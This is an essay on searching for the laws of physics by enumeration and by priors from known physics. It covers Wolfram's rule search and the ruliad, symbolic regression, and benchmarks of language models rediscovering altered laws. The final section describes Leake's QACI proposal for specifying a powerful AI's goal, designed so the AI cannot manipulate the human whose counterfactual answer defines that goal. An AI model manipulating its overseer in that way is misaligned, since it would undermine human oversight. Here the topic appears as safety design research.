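Wolfram also looks for two positive features: space with a finite dimension and *causal invariance*, which concerns the order of updates.

A rule can often apply in several places at once, and nothing determines which replacement comes first. Wolfram illustrates this with strings of letters and a rule that turns BA into AB. Starting from BBBAAA, you can make the swaps in many orders, but every order takes nine swaps and ends at AAABBB. The swaps also depend on one another in the same way each time. Wolfram calls the graph of these dependencies the causal graph. A rule is causally invariant if every order of updating gives the same causal graph.

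Wolfram's argument for special relativity starts with observers inside the system. They are part of the same network as everything else, so they can detect only which events influence which. To describe the whole universe at one moment, an observer has to slice the causal graph into successive moments, and a moving observer slices it at a different angle. Each way of slicing corresponds to a different order of updating. If the rule is causally invariant, all these orders give the same causal graph, so all the observers find the same laws, which is the central principle of special relativity.

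In the string example, influence travels at most one letter per step, and this limit serves as the speed of light. According to Wolfram, an observer moving at 0.3 times that speed experiences exactly the time dilation that relativity predicts, a slowdown of about 5 per cent.

However, the causal graph in this example is a perfectly regular grid. For other rules, Wolfram adds caveats about how irregular the causal graph may be. Causal invariance makes observers agree about causes and effects, but the formulas for time and distance also seem to require a causal graph that resembles ordinary spacetime at large scales. Someone would have to show this resemblance for each rule.

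General relativity concerns curvature, which also affects the counts. A circle drawn on a sphere encloses less area than a circle of the same radius on a flat sheet. In general, the number of elements within distance $r$ is proportional to

$$r^d\left(1-\frac{R}{6(d+2)}\,r^2+\dots\right)$$

where $R$ measures the curvature. Wolfram does a similar count in the causal graph and interprets extra causal links as energy. He then argues that space can keep a finite dimension on large scales only if curvature and energy balance as in Einstein's equations.

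The derivation assumes that the updates are random enough for averages to work, and that the distances of interest are much longer than one connection and much shorter than the universe. Wolfram compares this with deriving the equations of fluid flow from the motion of molecules, and admits that nobody has yet made it rigorous.

Even if both derivations hold, every causally invariant rule that meets the other conditions would obey relativity, so we can't use relativity to tell which of them is our universe's. Wolfram accepts this, and writes that many features of physics seem to be generic and that his results therefore reveal little about how simple the final rule is.

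### A precedent in logic

Wolfram's best evidence that such a search can work comes from mathematics. He listed possible axiom systems in order and looked for the familiar ones. He recounts in *My Hobby* that Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, was about the 50,000th. Finding one item among 50,000 is a search of about 16 bits.

The system he found has a single axiom:

$$((a\cdot b)\cdot c)\cdot(a\cdot((a\cdot c)\cdot a))=c$$

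The dot can stand for "not both", which is true unless both of its inputs are true. Checking the axiom means confirming that "not both" satisfies it, which takes an eight-line truth table, and then proving that all the other laws of Boolean algebra follow from it. Wolfram needed advanced automated theorem-proving software for the proof.

The precedent only partly supports the search for a universe. It shows that a familiar structure can appear early in a list of simple systems, even when nobody would recognise it from the formula. But logicians already knew that Boolean algebra has short axiom systems, whereas nobody knows whether our universe has a short rule. Logicians also had a complete description of Boolean algebra, so a proof could settle whether a candidate was equivalent. Physicists have no such description of the universe, and even a rule that reproduced every known law could turn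 out to be wrong.

### Plausible universes first

Plain enumeration means running every program a step at a time, in order of size. In *Introducing the Computable Universe*, computer scientist Hector Zenil (2012) describes an alternative that he credits to Wolfram. Zenil suggests that if the programs are short enough, a searcher could start with some plausible universes and run them for longer, checking each program and letting the apparently complex ones unfold.

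If there are a billion rules and a long run takes a billion steps, giving every rule a long run would take $10^{18}$ steps. If a short run of a thousand steps first eliminates all but one rule in a thousand, the total drops to about $10^{15}$ steps, a thousandfold reduction, or about 10 bits. Even a perfect filter could not reduce the total below $10^{12}$ steps, because every rule still needs a short run. Early tests therefore reduce the average computation per rule without reducing the number of rules that must be tested.

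Zenil's criterion is complexity, not resemblance to known physics, so a rule that fills the network with noise would pass as easily as one that makes atoms. A rule that becomes complex only later would fail, so it would be sensible to reserve some of the search time for rules that look unpromising.

Zenil also suggests that if our universe is simple, many programs probably generate it. But under the universal prior, the extra programs speed up the search by at most a constant factor.

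### Why our universe would be hard to recognise

The rules that pass the early tests are difficult to evaluate. Wolfram describes candidate universes that grow to millions or billions of elements, yet he can determine only that they are doing something complicated.

Reading a rule is unlikely to show whether it produces our universe. Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for all programs. Wolfram also argues that a really small rule has no room for an explicit "3" to set the number of dimensions or for the masses of particles, and almost certainly no room for even a notion of space or time.

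This argument works only if the rule is tiny. The number 3 takes two bits to write, and a program for a three-dimensional grid is barely longer than one for a two-dimensional grid. A program of 16,000 bits would have plenty of room for the dimensions and the masses. If our universe has a rule short enough to find by enumeration, the rule probably doesn't look like physics, because enumeration will never reach one long enough to do so.

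Running the rule is also difficult. Wolfram thinks our universe may contain $10^{400}$ elements and that the rule may have acted $10^{500}$ times so far, whereas his experiments apply a rule a few thousand times.

Mathematics might let us derive a rule's large-scale laws, except for what Wolfram calls *computational irreducibility*. The only way to find out what many systems will do is to carry out every step. Wolfram believes this is true of almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple. If he is right, someone could have the correct rule for our universe and still be unable to derive its large-scale laws.

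Wolfram hopes to get around this by using the features of irreducible systems that are still predictable. For example, we can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. The dimension of a network may be another such feature, and Wolfram takes his derivations of relativity as a sign that the predictable features match known physics. He had already argued in *A New Kind of Science* that small simulations combined with mathematical deduction should be enough to show whether a candidate rule could be right. In 2007 he was trying to build software for "universe identification", which would in effect have to repeat the history of physics in a millisecond.

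Wolfram considers it hopeless to work backwards from the known laws of physics to the rule, as physicists might prefer to do. His example is rule 94, one of the 256 simplest cellular automata, which produces an intricate picture. He sees no serious possibility of working out the rule from the picture's overall features.

The example shows that the difficulty of finding a rule depends on what the searcher can see. Someone who can see the individual cells can read most or all of the rule from the picture, because the rule has only eight cases, one for each combination of a cell and its two neighbours. But physicists can't see the elements of Wolfram's networks, if they exist, so they have to work from overall features.

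Known physics guides Wolfram's choice of networks over grids and his tests of the networks' behaviour, but not the order in which he searches the rules. A search for equations can give more weight to those similar to equations that worked before, but Wolfram has no earlier successful rule to use in this way.

### The 2020 project and its critics

Wolfram returned to the search in October 2019 with two young physicists, Jonathan Gorard and Max Piskunov. They launched the Wolfram Physics Project in April 2020 with a 448-page technical exposition and a public registry of nearly a thousand rules. Wolfram did not think any of these rules described our universe, though he was "not completely sure", but he was certain that the basic framework was right.

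The physicists Adam Becker interviewed for Scientific American's *Physicists Criticize Stephen Wolfram’s ‘Theory of Everything’* (2020) were not convinced. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, objected that the framework is so flexible that its supporters could graft any physics onto it. He compared Wolfram's results to a magic trick in which the magician assumes a rabbit is coming out of the hat and then marvels when it does. Gorard partly agreed, saying "We're just kind of fitting things," but he said the purpose was to search systematically for rules that match our universe.

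Daniel Harlow, a physicist at MIT, pointed out that experiments have confirmed some predictions of existing theories to one part in 10 billion, while Wolfram's successes were "at best, qualitative". Wolfram replied that he had reproduced relativity and the core of quantum mechanics, which are the source of those predictions.

This reply doesn't supply the numbers that the search needs. A wrong rule would match a measured constant to one part in 10 billion by luck only about once in 10 billion tries. Such a match provides about 33 bits of evidence, more than enough to single out one rule among the roughly hundred million that replace two triples with three. One such match would largely solve the recognition problem for small rules. At the time of the article, Wolfram and Gorard had found no rule that met their requirements, and without one they couldn't make concrete new predictions.

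Aaronson had also raised an earlier objection in his 2002 review of *A New Kind of Science*, where he showed that Wolfram's deterministic model is incompatible with the combination of special relativity and the observed violations of Bell's inequality. Single Lunch's blog post *Why Stephen Wolfram's research program is a dead end* (2020) argues that this result still applies to the new project. It isn't clear that it does, because Aaronson's argument was about a single history, while the newer models follow every possible order of updating at once, somewhat like the branches of many-worlds.

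Other physicists complained about how Wolfram announced the project. Katie Mack saw no reason for him to bypass peer review, and Sean Carroll thought that short papers on specific problems would have been more effective. Wolfram told Becker that he considers anonymous peer review corrupt. A year later, he wrote in *How's It Going?* (2021) that the project was "looking even better" because the models continued to fit known physics and had uses in other fields.

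### From one rule to all of them

Finding the rule would raise the question of why our universe follows that rule and not another. Wolfram's answer is that the universe follows every possible rule. In *The Concept of the Ruliad*, he defines the *ruliad* as the result of following all possible computational rules in all possible ways, from every starting condition and for infinitely many steps.

The ruliad is close to Schmidhuber's program that computes every universe, except that it merges identical states. In one of Wolfram's examples, the rules multiply a number by any integer. Starting from 1, you can multiply by 2 and then by 3, or by 3 and then by 2, and both paths lead to the same point, 6. In Schmidhuber's scheme, two programs with the same output stay separate, and each adds weight to that output. Wolfram's definition has no weights. *Ruliology* (2023) interprets sections of the ruliad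 as possible histories of a universe.

Wolfram argues that although everything happens in the ruliad, we see particular laws because observers like us sample only a tiny part of it, in a particular way. We can do very little computation compared with what goes on around us, and we believe we persist through time with a single thread of experience. He claims that any observer with these two features will find general relativity and quantum mechanics. Similarly, anyone who can't follow individual molecules will find the ordinary gas laws, almost regardless of what the molecules are like. A very different alien might sample the ruliad differently and find different laws.

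Wolfram's *Observer Theory* develops this by treating observers as structures within the ruliad that reduce a lot of detail to a summary. Wiles's *Computational Metaphysics* surveys about five years of work on the ruliad and on how bounded observers extract regular patterns from it.

By 2020 Wolfram had concluded that any rule capable of universal computation can describe our universe, given a suitable language for describing what the rule does. Our senses and instruments fix part of that language, so there is still a definite rule to find, but which rule it is depends partly on us.

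The ruliad doesn't obviously shorten the search, because a program that locates observers like us within it might take as many bits as the rule it replaces. It would help if Wolfram's two features determined the laws, since they take few bits to state. But even on his account, they lead only to general relativity and quantum mechanics. Specifying the particle masses, for example, would take extra bits.

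### Recognising worlds by their appearance

Automatic recognition has had some success with much simpler worlds. The field of artificial life studies lifelike behaviour in simulations, which researchers have mostly found by manual design and trial and error. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life With Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASAL, a system that searches for such simulations automatically and evaluates them with foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on very broad data.

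The main model, CLIP, converts images and text into points in the same abstract space, so that a picture lands close to a description of it. ASAL runs a simulation, gives the resulting images to the model, and adjusts the simulation's settings to improve a score. Sakana AI, the company behind the project, lists three kinds of search:

- In a search for a target, the user describes something in words, and ASAL looks for a simulation whose images match the description.
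- In a search for lasting novelty, ASAL looks for a simulation that keeps producing new things as it runs.
- In a search for variety, ASAL tries to show the whole range of simulations that are possible.

The 2024 preprint of the same paper describes several of the test worlds. In Boids, simulated birds share a neural network that steers each bird left or right according to its nearest neighbours. In Particle Life, several types of particle interact on a flat surface. Lenia is a version of the Game of Life with continuous space and time. The team also tested DINOv2, a model trained only on images, which can't search for a target because it doesn't process text.

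Kumar and colleagues found new lifelike forms in Lenia and Boids, as well as cellular automata resembling the Game of Life that kept producing novelty. A rule of that type specifies only what happens to a live cell and to a dead cell for each number of live neighbours from 0 to 8, so there are 262,144 rules, few enough for a computer to try them all. Lenia has far more possibilities, and there the team centred the search on a solution that Chan had published in 2020. This orders candidates by their resemblance to an earlier success, and Wolfram's search has no earlier success to start from.

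A follow-up, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), also automates the choice of target by having a second model, Gemma-3, propose new targets either one at a time or as a sequence. The paper reports interesting open-ended behaviour in Lenia from both versions.

These systems recognise how a simulation looks, not the laws it follows. A pattern in Lenia can resemble a living cell under a microscope without having any chemistry. Wolfram's networks are even harder to assess this way because they have no inherent appearance. Wolfram illustrates this by drawing the same grid in four ways that look quite different but have identical connections. An image model's output would depend partly on the drawing software, so a recogniser for networks would need to use quantities that don't depend on the drawing, such as the number of elements within $r$ steps of a given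 element.

Scale is another obstacle. If our universe contains $10^{400}$ elements, the volume of a single atom contains roughly $10^{290}$ of them. Even if the rule were correct, a run with a billion elements would show a region far smaller than an atom, and CLIP's training data contains no photographs of anything like that.

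## Equation search guided by known physics

*Symbolic regression* is the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Ordinary regression only adjusts the numbers in a formula chosen in advance, such as that of a straight line. A formula is a very small program that takes inputs and prints a prediction, so here too the searcher can either go through the candidates by length or start with those that resemble known physics. Formulas are small enough that researchers have run both kinds of search and measured the results.

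### How the number of formulas grows

A symbolic regression program usually stores a formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or adjustable constants at the tips. The formula's length is the number of symbols in the tree, so $x+a$ has length 3 and $a\times x+b$ has length 5.

To count the trees of length $k$, look at the top symbol. If it is an operator with one input, such as a reciprocal, the other $k-1$ symbols form a single smaller formula. If it has two inputs, such as a plus sign, the other symbols form two smaller formulas. With $u$ one-input operators and $b$ two-input operators, the number of formulas is

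$$N(k)=u\,N(k-1)+b\sum_{i=1}^{k-2}N(i)\,N(k-1-i)$$

The count starts from $N(1)=2$, for the variable $x$ and an adjustable constant.

| Length | Using only + and × | Adding −, ÷, powers and reciprocals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 22 |
| 5 | 64 | 522 |
| 7 | 640 | 16,302 |
| 9 | 7,168 | 588,562 |

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) used the larger set of operators to generate every formula up to length 10. This produced 5.2 million formulas, but many were equivalent. For example, $x+a$ equals $a+x$, and $a+b+x$ is no more flexible than $a+x$ because the constants can take any value. Algebra software merged the duplicates it could find, leaving 134,234 formulas.

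That is a 39-fold reduction, or about 5 bits, without using any physics. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can find every duplicate among programs in general, and the software misses some even among formulas.

Generating the formulas of length 10 took 46 minutes on 196 processor cores. Bartlett and colleagues found that each extra symbol multiplies the time by about 12. At that rate, generating the formulas of length 15 would take about 22 years on the same machines.

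### Trying everything in order of length

Most symbolic regression programs keep a population of formulas, change and recombine them at random, and retain the ones that fit best, rather than trying every formula. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out that the probability of such a search missing any given good formula is unknown and not always small.

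Bartlett and colleagues compared their exhaustive search with four other programs on 100,000 exact data points from a formula the programs were not given. At length 7 the exhaustive search found $y=b\,a^{x^2}$, with $a$ and $b$ within about one part in a hundred million of $1/\sqrt{e}$ and $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, the values that give the standard bell curve. The other programs, two of which ran for ten hours on 24 cores, also found the best short formulas. At greater lengths they typically found worse ones, sometimes with errors many orders of magnitude larger.

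The exhaustive search ranks formulas by a score that doesn't depend on physics, their *description length*. This is the amount of information needed to state the formula, its constants and the remaining errors in the data. A formula with $k$ symbols of $n$ different kinds adds $k\log n$ to this length, so shorter formulas do better, much as they do under the universal prior.

That became a problem when they applied the method to the expansion of the universe. General relativity leads to the Friedmann equation, which in the standard model of cosmology has the form

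$$H^2=\theta_0+\theta_1x^3$$

The Friedmann equation here has the form $H^2=\theta_0+\theta_1x^3$, where $H$ is the expansion rate and $x$ is the factor by which light has stretched since it was emitted. The constant term comes from dark energy and the cubic term from matter. On data from 1,590 supernovae, this equation ranked 37th. It scored about 7 bits worse than the top-ranked equation, $H^2=\theta_0x^x$, which physicists would be unlikely to propose.

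It lost partly by coincidence. Matter makes up about a third of the universe's energy, and for that value the two curves are almost identical at the distances where most of the supernovae lie. On a smaller set of 32 measurements based on ageing stars, the Friedmann equation came 39th. Simulations suggested that it would come first with about a thousand such measurements at current precision, or with ten if they were accurate to 5 per cent instead of about 20.

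### Weights learned from existing formulas

A physicist would reject $x^x$ because it hardly ever appears in physics. The *Bayesian machine scientist*, by Guimerà and colleagues, turns this kind of judgement into a prior. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) reports that they collected 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia and counted how often each operator occurs. They then chose weights so that, without data, the program generates formulas that resemble the collection. Given data, the program makes random changes to a formula and accepts or rejects each one based on the prior and how well the formula fits the data. The 2023 paper replaced the Wikipedia prior with one designed for studying how gases stick to surfaces.

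Counting operators ignores how they are arranged. The formulas $\sin(x_0)+\sin(x_1)$ and $\sin(\sin(x_0+x_1))$ contain the same symbols and so get the same weight, though the first is far more common in physics. To fix this, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors for symbolic regression*, made the weight of each symbol depend on the operator directly above it in the expression tree. They learned these weights from 161 formulas, 120 of them from physics textbooks. Combinations that never occur in the collection still get some weight.

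They tested it on five standard formulas with a lot of noise added to the data. They compared the original description length with the same score using the learned prior in place of $k\log n$.

| True formula | Effect of the learned prior |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{x}$ | Worse: the true formula often came third |
| $1.57+2.43x$ | Worse: it came first only with about 10,000 data points |
| $1.3+0.13\sqrt{x}$ | Worse: it never came first |
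| $-2.13+0.13\sin x$ | About the same |
| $213.81\,(1-e^{-0.547x})$ | Better: it came first with less data |

The prior helped with only one of the five, an exponential approach to a limit that could easily come from a physics textbook. More surprisingly, it did harm on $\sqrt{x}$, even though square roots are familiar. The search chose $x^a$, which fits the same data, and Bartlett and colleagues suspect that this happened because general powers are more common than square roots in the collection.

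The learned prior did much better on the supernova data, which tested it on real physics. The Friedmann equation rose to fourth place, and $x^x$ disappeared from the top four. The Friedmann equation wasn't among the 161 formulas, so its rise was not just memorisation. But two other versions of the method, which treated the constants differently, still ranked a rather odd formula first.

The prior's ranking saved no search time, because the program had already fitted every formula before the prior ranked them. For someone inspecting the formulas one by one from the top of the ranking, reaching the right one fourth instead of 37th would cut the number inspected by a factor of about nine, or about 3 bits.

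### Proposals from language models

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and their training text contains far more than 161 formulas. They provide an ordering that nobody has to write down. Given a description of the problem and the variable names, a model generates likely formulas more often than unlikely ones. A formula that it generates with probability 1/1,000 appears about once in a thousand attempts, even if it would be far down a list ordered by length.

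Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, compared three systems of this kind:

- In LLM-SR, the model writes each formula as a short Python function with adjustable constants. The system fits the constants to the data, and the model then modifies and combines the most successful functions.
- LaSR asks the model to describe in words what the successful formulas have in common, and uses these descriptions to guide both the model and an ordinary evolutionary search.
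- In SGA, the model proposes a law and a physical simulation adjusts its constants.

The usual tests can overstate how well these systems discover laws, because the problems come from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, which the models have almost certainly seen. Shojaee and colleagues found that on such problems the error falls sharply within the first few attempts, as if the model were recalling the answer. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports that a language model exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman formulas, and interprets this as a sign of recall. That result alone doesn't prove recall, since a good search would also find some of the shorter formulas.

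Recalling a known formula is acceptable if the goal is only to obtain that formula, since a physics-based ordering is meant to reach known physics sooner. But a score based on recall doesn't measure how well the search would find a new law.

### Familiar laws in disguise

*LLM-SRBench* contains 239 problems designed to make recall harder. For 111 of them, Shojaee and colleagues solved a Feynman formula for a different variable, which keeps the physics the same but makes the formula look less familiar. For example, a problem about the gravitational force between two masses could become one about the distance between them, given the force. The other 128 combine known terms with invented ones in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science.

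Each system could call its language model 1,000 times per problem. LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had the highest success rate on the rearranged formulas, at 31.5 per cent. Without any data, GPT-4o-mini got 7.2 per cent. Most of the successes therefore depended on combining the model's knowledge with measurements.

The best score the paper gives on the invented terms, 28.1 per cent, is for materials science alone. In physics the best score was 9.9 per cent. Across all four fields, weighted by number of problems, the best system solved about 14 per cent.

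Shojaee and colleagues also compared the rearranged formulas with original Feynman formulas of the same length. The rearranged ones were substantially harder, even among formulas with at most 15 symbols, so length does not explain the difference. The gap looks like good evidence that the systems rely on the familiar form of a law, although some of it must come from how the problems were selected. The researchers had removed the rearranged problems that a language model could solve without data, but had not filtered the originals in this way.

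The test may also err in the other direction, by understating how much worse the systems would do on a law they could not recognise. *A-SR* (2026) warns that a rearranged formula can keep recognisable pieces of the original, and that the problem description still gives useful hints.

A cleaner experiment would keep the law the same and remove the hints. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2025) is a set of interactive physics problems in which the experimenter controls how much prior knowledge the model receives. *LLM-ACES* similarly replaces all the meaningful names with labels such as $x_0$ and $x_1$.

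### Changing the laws themselves

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) goes further by changing the laws. It alters operators or exponents in 12 laws, including Newton's law of gravitation and Hooke's law for springs, to make 108 new versions. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives the example of gravity weakening as $1/r^{1.5}$ instead of $1/r^2$. The units of the physical constant change to keep the equation dimensionally consistent.

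The easy laws differ from the original by one or two changes, and the medium and hard laws each add one or two more. The model chooses its own experiments and submits a law. The law counts as correct if it has the right form, whatever the values of its constants.

Each altered law also appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest, the model directly measures the quantity in the law, such as the force between two masses. In the harder settings, it has to infer the law from a larger system, such as an orbit, and is given the other equations. The table gives the percentage of correct laws for five of the 11 models tested.

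| Model | Easy law, measured directly | Hard law, measured directly | Hard law in a complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 16.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.9 | 52.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.9 | 23.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

From left to right, the first step makes the law both less familiar and more complicated, and the second keeps the same law but makes the experiment harder. GPT-5, the strongest model, lost less than 3 points at the first step and 47 at the second, so its main obstacle was the experiment rather than the distance from known physics. Qwen3-235B lost 58 points at the first step, so weaker models do struggle with the laws themselves, but we can't tell how much of that is due to unfamiliarity and how much to complexity.

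The comparison has no scores for the unaltered laws. Still, GPT-5 succeeded nine times out of ten when the altered law was easy to measure, so knowing the real law can't have done much harm in those cases.

### The same problem with and without the familiar law

A successor to these tests, *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), also includes the unaltered laws. It pairs each one with an altered version that has the same inputs, ranges and experimental rules. It uses 20 classical laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' training data ended. The nine models tested include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

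When the models received four measurements and no list of candidate formulas, the average success rates were:

| Source of the law | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Classical science | 58.6% | 0% |
| Papers from 2026 | 21.3% | 8.9% |

No model recovered any of the altered classical laws. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' prior for the familiar law outweighs the evidence. Another explanation is that the prior stopped helping. Four measurements may be enough to confirm a familiar law but far too few to work out an unfamiliar one. In that case, an unbiased search would also have failed on the altered laws, and the drop from 58.6 per cent measures how much the prior contributed to the original score.

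The second row of the table helps to separate the two explanations. The models could not have memorised the relations from 2026, yet altering those relations also reduced the score, so some of the drop probably comes from the alterations making the formulas harder. The models did even worse on the altered classical laws than on the altered new relations, as we would expect if knowing the original law misleads them. But the two groups cover different subjects and their alterations followed different protocols, so this comparison is only suggestive.

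Letting the models choose their own experiments didn't help much. The best success rate on altered classical laws was 1.7 per cent (one run out of 60). A model stops experimenting once its confidence in its leading hypothesis is high enough, so high confidence in the familiar law could end the experiments too early. On altered relations from 2026, GPT-6 Astra improved from 9.7 to 16.7 per cent when it could choose its experiments, while GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 8.3 to 1.4 per cent.

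GPT-5 found about 90 per cent of the easy altered laws in *NewtonBench*, while a newer model finds almost none in *SciGame*. Grading explains at least part of this difference. *NewtonBench* ignores the values of constants, whereas *SciGame* requires accurate predictions on new inputs and exactly the right expression. The two also alter laws in different ways. The near-zero scores therefore don't mean that current models are unable to abandon a familiar law.

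The older scores are out of date for current language models. GPT-4.1 averaged 5.8 per cent on *NewtonBench*, and GPT-5, released about four months later, averaged 75.9 per cent. The *LLM-SRBench* results come from even weaker models, so 31.5 per cent is not a reliable estimate for today's models. *SciGame* is the better guide to 2026 models, and the gap between scores on familiar and altered laws is still large there.

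A better search order can't prevent every failure, because a model can find a good formula and then submit a different one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports that models don't consistently choose the best law among the candidates they have already produced.

### From formulas to universes

The most obvious difference between a formula and a universe is the length of their descriptions. A formula of length 10, built from a set of eight symbols, takes at most 30 bits to write down, and 18 bits are enough to identify any of the 134,234 formulas that remain after duplicates are removed. Hutter's optimistic estimate for the known laws of physics is 16,000 bits.

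Checking a candidate also takes much less computation. A computer can test a formula for the expansion of the universe by fitting one or two constants and comparing the predictions with 1,590 supernovae. To test a world program, it would have to simulate the history up to the supernovae and then find them in the simulation. The supernova comparison was still not decisive, because $x^x$ scored better than the right equation.

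In equation search, nearly correct formulas also earn partial credit. A law with an exponent of 1.9 instead of 2 fits almost as well as the true one, so an evolutionary search or a language model can improve its guess step by step. But a world program with one wrong symbol might produce a universe with nothing recognisable in it. Without partial credit, Silva's conservation law applies, and each bit of prior knowledge saves at most about one bit of search. We shouldn't expect the gains from feedback in equation search to carry over to world programs unless someone finds a score that rewards nearly correct universes.

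The altered laws are also very close to the real ones. Newton's law of gravitation has nine symbols when written as an expression tree. If each symbol had ten possible replacements, there would be only 90 laws one change away, and a search that started from the real law could try them all almost immediately. An ordering based on known physics should therefore do well on most of the altered laws, and the poor scores reflect how language models use their knowledge more than a limit on such orderings. The benchmarks don't include anything like a universe without masses, distances or forces, which would be a much harder test.

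A badly chosen prior would probably also harm a search for world programs. The learned weights made $\sqrt{x}$ harder to find because of an accident in a collection of 161 formulas, and any language for writing world programs will contain similar accidents. Someone searching for formulas can discover the mistake by also running the exhaustive search, at least up to length 10, but an exhaustive search for universes is far too slow to provide this check.

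## Locating our world among all computations

The earlier searches aim to find a program and run it. QACI, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Tamsin Leake, instead uses an ordering of worlds in a mathematical expression meant to refer to a particular person at a particular computer on Earth without describing either of them. The expression ranges over all possible computations, and their weights determine which one it refers to. Nobody would ever carry out this search, so a poor ordering wouldn't waste time as it does in Wolfram's, but it could make the expression refer to the wrong world.

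QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval" and, according to *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, is pronounced "quashy". Leake, who founded the research organisation Orthogonal, explained the idea in 2023 in a dialogue between characters from the anime *Evangelion*. Julia Persson helped turn it into mathematics. In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson define most of the steps precisely and leave a few as sketches.

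### What the answer is for

Leake wants to give a powerful AI its goal as a mathematical expression that scores every possible action from 0 to 1. The AI chooses a single action, such as a command for a computer to execute. Leake expects this action to build and launch a better AI.

The scores come from a person. Before the AI starts, a computer generates a long random file, called the question. If the file happens to contain readable text, the person has about a week to write a reply. In reality it contains random bits, so there is nothing to reply to. The expression refers to the reply the person would have written if the file had contained a request for a good way to score actions. That reply may itself be a formula that puts a new question to the same person in the same week, so the person could think for a very long time by passing notes from one imagined week to the next. The AI can't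 manipulate the person, because the real week is over before anyone launches the AI.

Evaluating the expression exactly would mean computing whole universes from their beginnings, so the AI would have to guess. Leake argues that such guesses are often easy. For example, people could sensibly answer whether a man in this room is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle, even if the question were phrased in terms of every computation that leads to this room.

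### Weights for starting states and time steps

A hypothesis about the world begins with a starting state, which contains both the initial conditions and the laws. In the formalism it is a tape of 0s and 1s for a universal computer. Leake and Persson read the tape as a binary number $N$ and give it a weight of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{1}{(N+1)^2}$$

The constant makes the weights add up to 1. For example, a tape that represents the number 5 has weight 0.61/36, or about 1.7 per cent. A tape of $\ell$ bits represents a number close to $2^\ell$, so its weight is around $4^{-\ell}$.

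The universal prior uses weights of $2^{-\ell}$, but only for programs that are never the beginning of another program, whereas here every tape counts. There are about $2^\ell$ tapes of length $\ell$, so weights of $2^{-\ell}$ would give each length a total of about 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Squaring the weights to $2^{-2\ell}$ makes the sum finite. Our world's weight is then about $2^{-32{,}000}$ if its laws take 16,000 bits, as Hutter optimistically estimated. This small weight does not by itself change which action is best, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Only our world's weight relative to other worlds that fit the same data matters.

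The machine then runs from the starting state, and each step gets a weight too. Leake and Persson make the weight of step $n$ proportional to $1/(n+1)^2$, which gives the millionth step a weight of about $6\times10^{-13}$. Halving the weight at every step, the obvious choice, would give it about $10^{-301{,}030}$, and worlds with a long history would effectively not count.

Leake has a philosophical reason for this, which draws on Scott Aaronson's paper *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. On this view, a process that takes a polynomial amount of computation does something, while one that takes an exponential amount gets its result as if by magic. A world with exponentially little weight should therefore count as not existing. Weights proportional to $1/n$ would fall too slowly, because their sum is infinite. Any exponent above 1 would work, and Leake chose 2 because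 it is simple.

The result is close to Schmidhuber's postulate about limited computing resources. The steps after step $n$ have a combined weight of about $0.6/n$, so everything that takes longer than $n$ steps gets a total weight at most inversely proportional to $n$. Schmidhuber derived this bound from a guess about how much computing a programmer could do, and Leake derived it from a view about what it means to exist. Neither argument seems strong enough to settle the exponent of $n$.

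### Why the machine is quantum

With these time weights, slowing a world's computation by some factor divides its weight by the square of that factor. If a classical computer needs $2^{300}$ operations to simulate each step of 300 entangled qubits, the weight falls by a factor of $2^{600}$. Leake therefore uses a universal quantum Turing machine, which avoids this slowdown, so QACI works whether or not BQP = BPP.

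The quantum machine's tape can be in a superposition, a combination of many possible contents. Each possible content has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives its probability. The weight of a world-state is its probability after $n$ steps multiplied by the weight of step $n$, summed over all $n$. World-states on different branches of a quantum history correspond to the worlds of Everett's interpretation.

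Using a quantum machine doesn't exclude any computable world. Leake and Persson point out that a universal quantum machine has at least one starting tape for every quantum algorithm, and ordinary computation is a special case of quantum computation. A world without quantum effects might run somewhat more slowly. If it ran ten times more slowly, its weight would fall by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. By comparison, the quantum machine saves 600 bits for 300 qubits.

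The language therefore favours worlds like ours only mildly. The machine has no built-in particles, fields or dimensions, so the tape still has to contain the physical laws.

The dialogue also addresses the objection that physics uses real numbers, which have infinitely many digits. Leake suggests a program that computes one step with one binary digit of precision, then starts again and computes two steps with two digits, and so on. It eventually computes any given moment so precisely that nobody inside the simulated world could distinguish it from an exact calculation. Reaching step $n$ takes about $n^2/2$ simulated steps, a polynomial slowdown, which Leake considers acceptable.

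### Files that identify our world

Most of the work of finding our world falls to data. Leake and Persson would supply two very large "observation" files, which might include:

- the mathematics of the plan and an explanation of it
- the AI's own code
- a copy of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet
- a copy of a large language model

Someone creates the first file before the question exists and the second between the question and the launch of the AI. The expression combines the files in five steps:

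1. Choose a starting state, weighted as above.
2. Find the first observation file in a later state of that universe.
3. Find the question file in the future of the state that contains the first observation file.
4. Find the second observation file, also in the future of that state, and reject the combination unless this file comes after the question.
5. Replace the question with a different text and find the answer in the future of the altered world.

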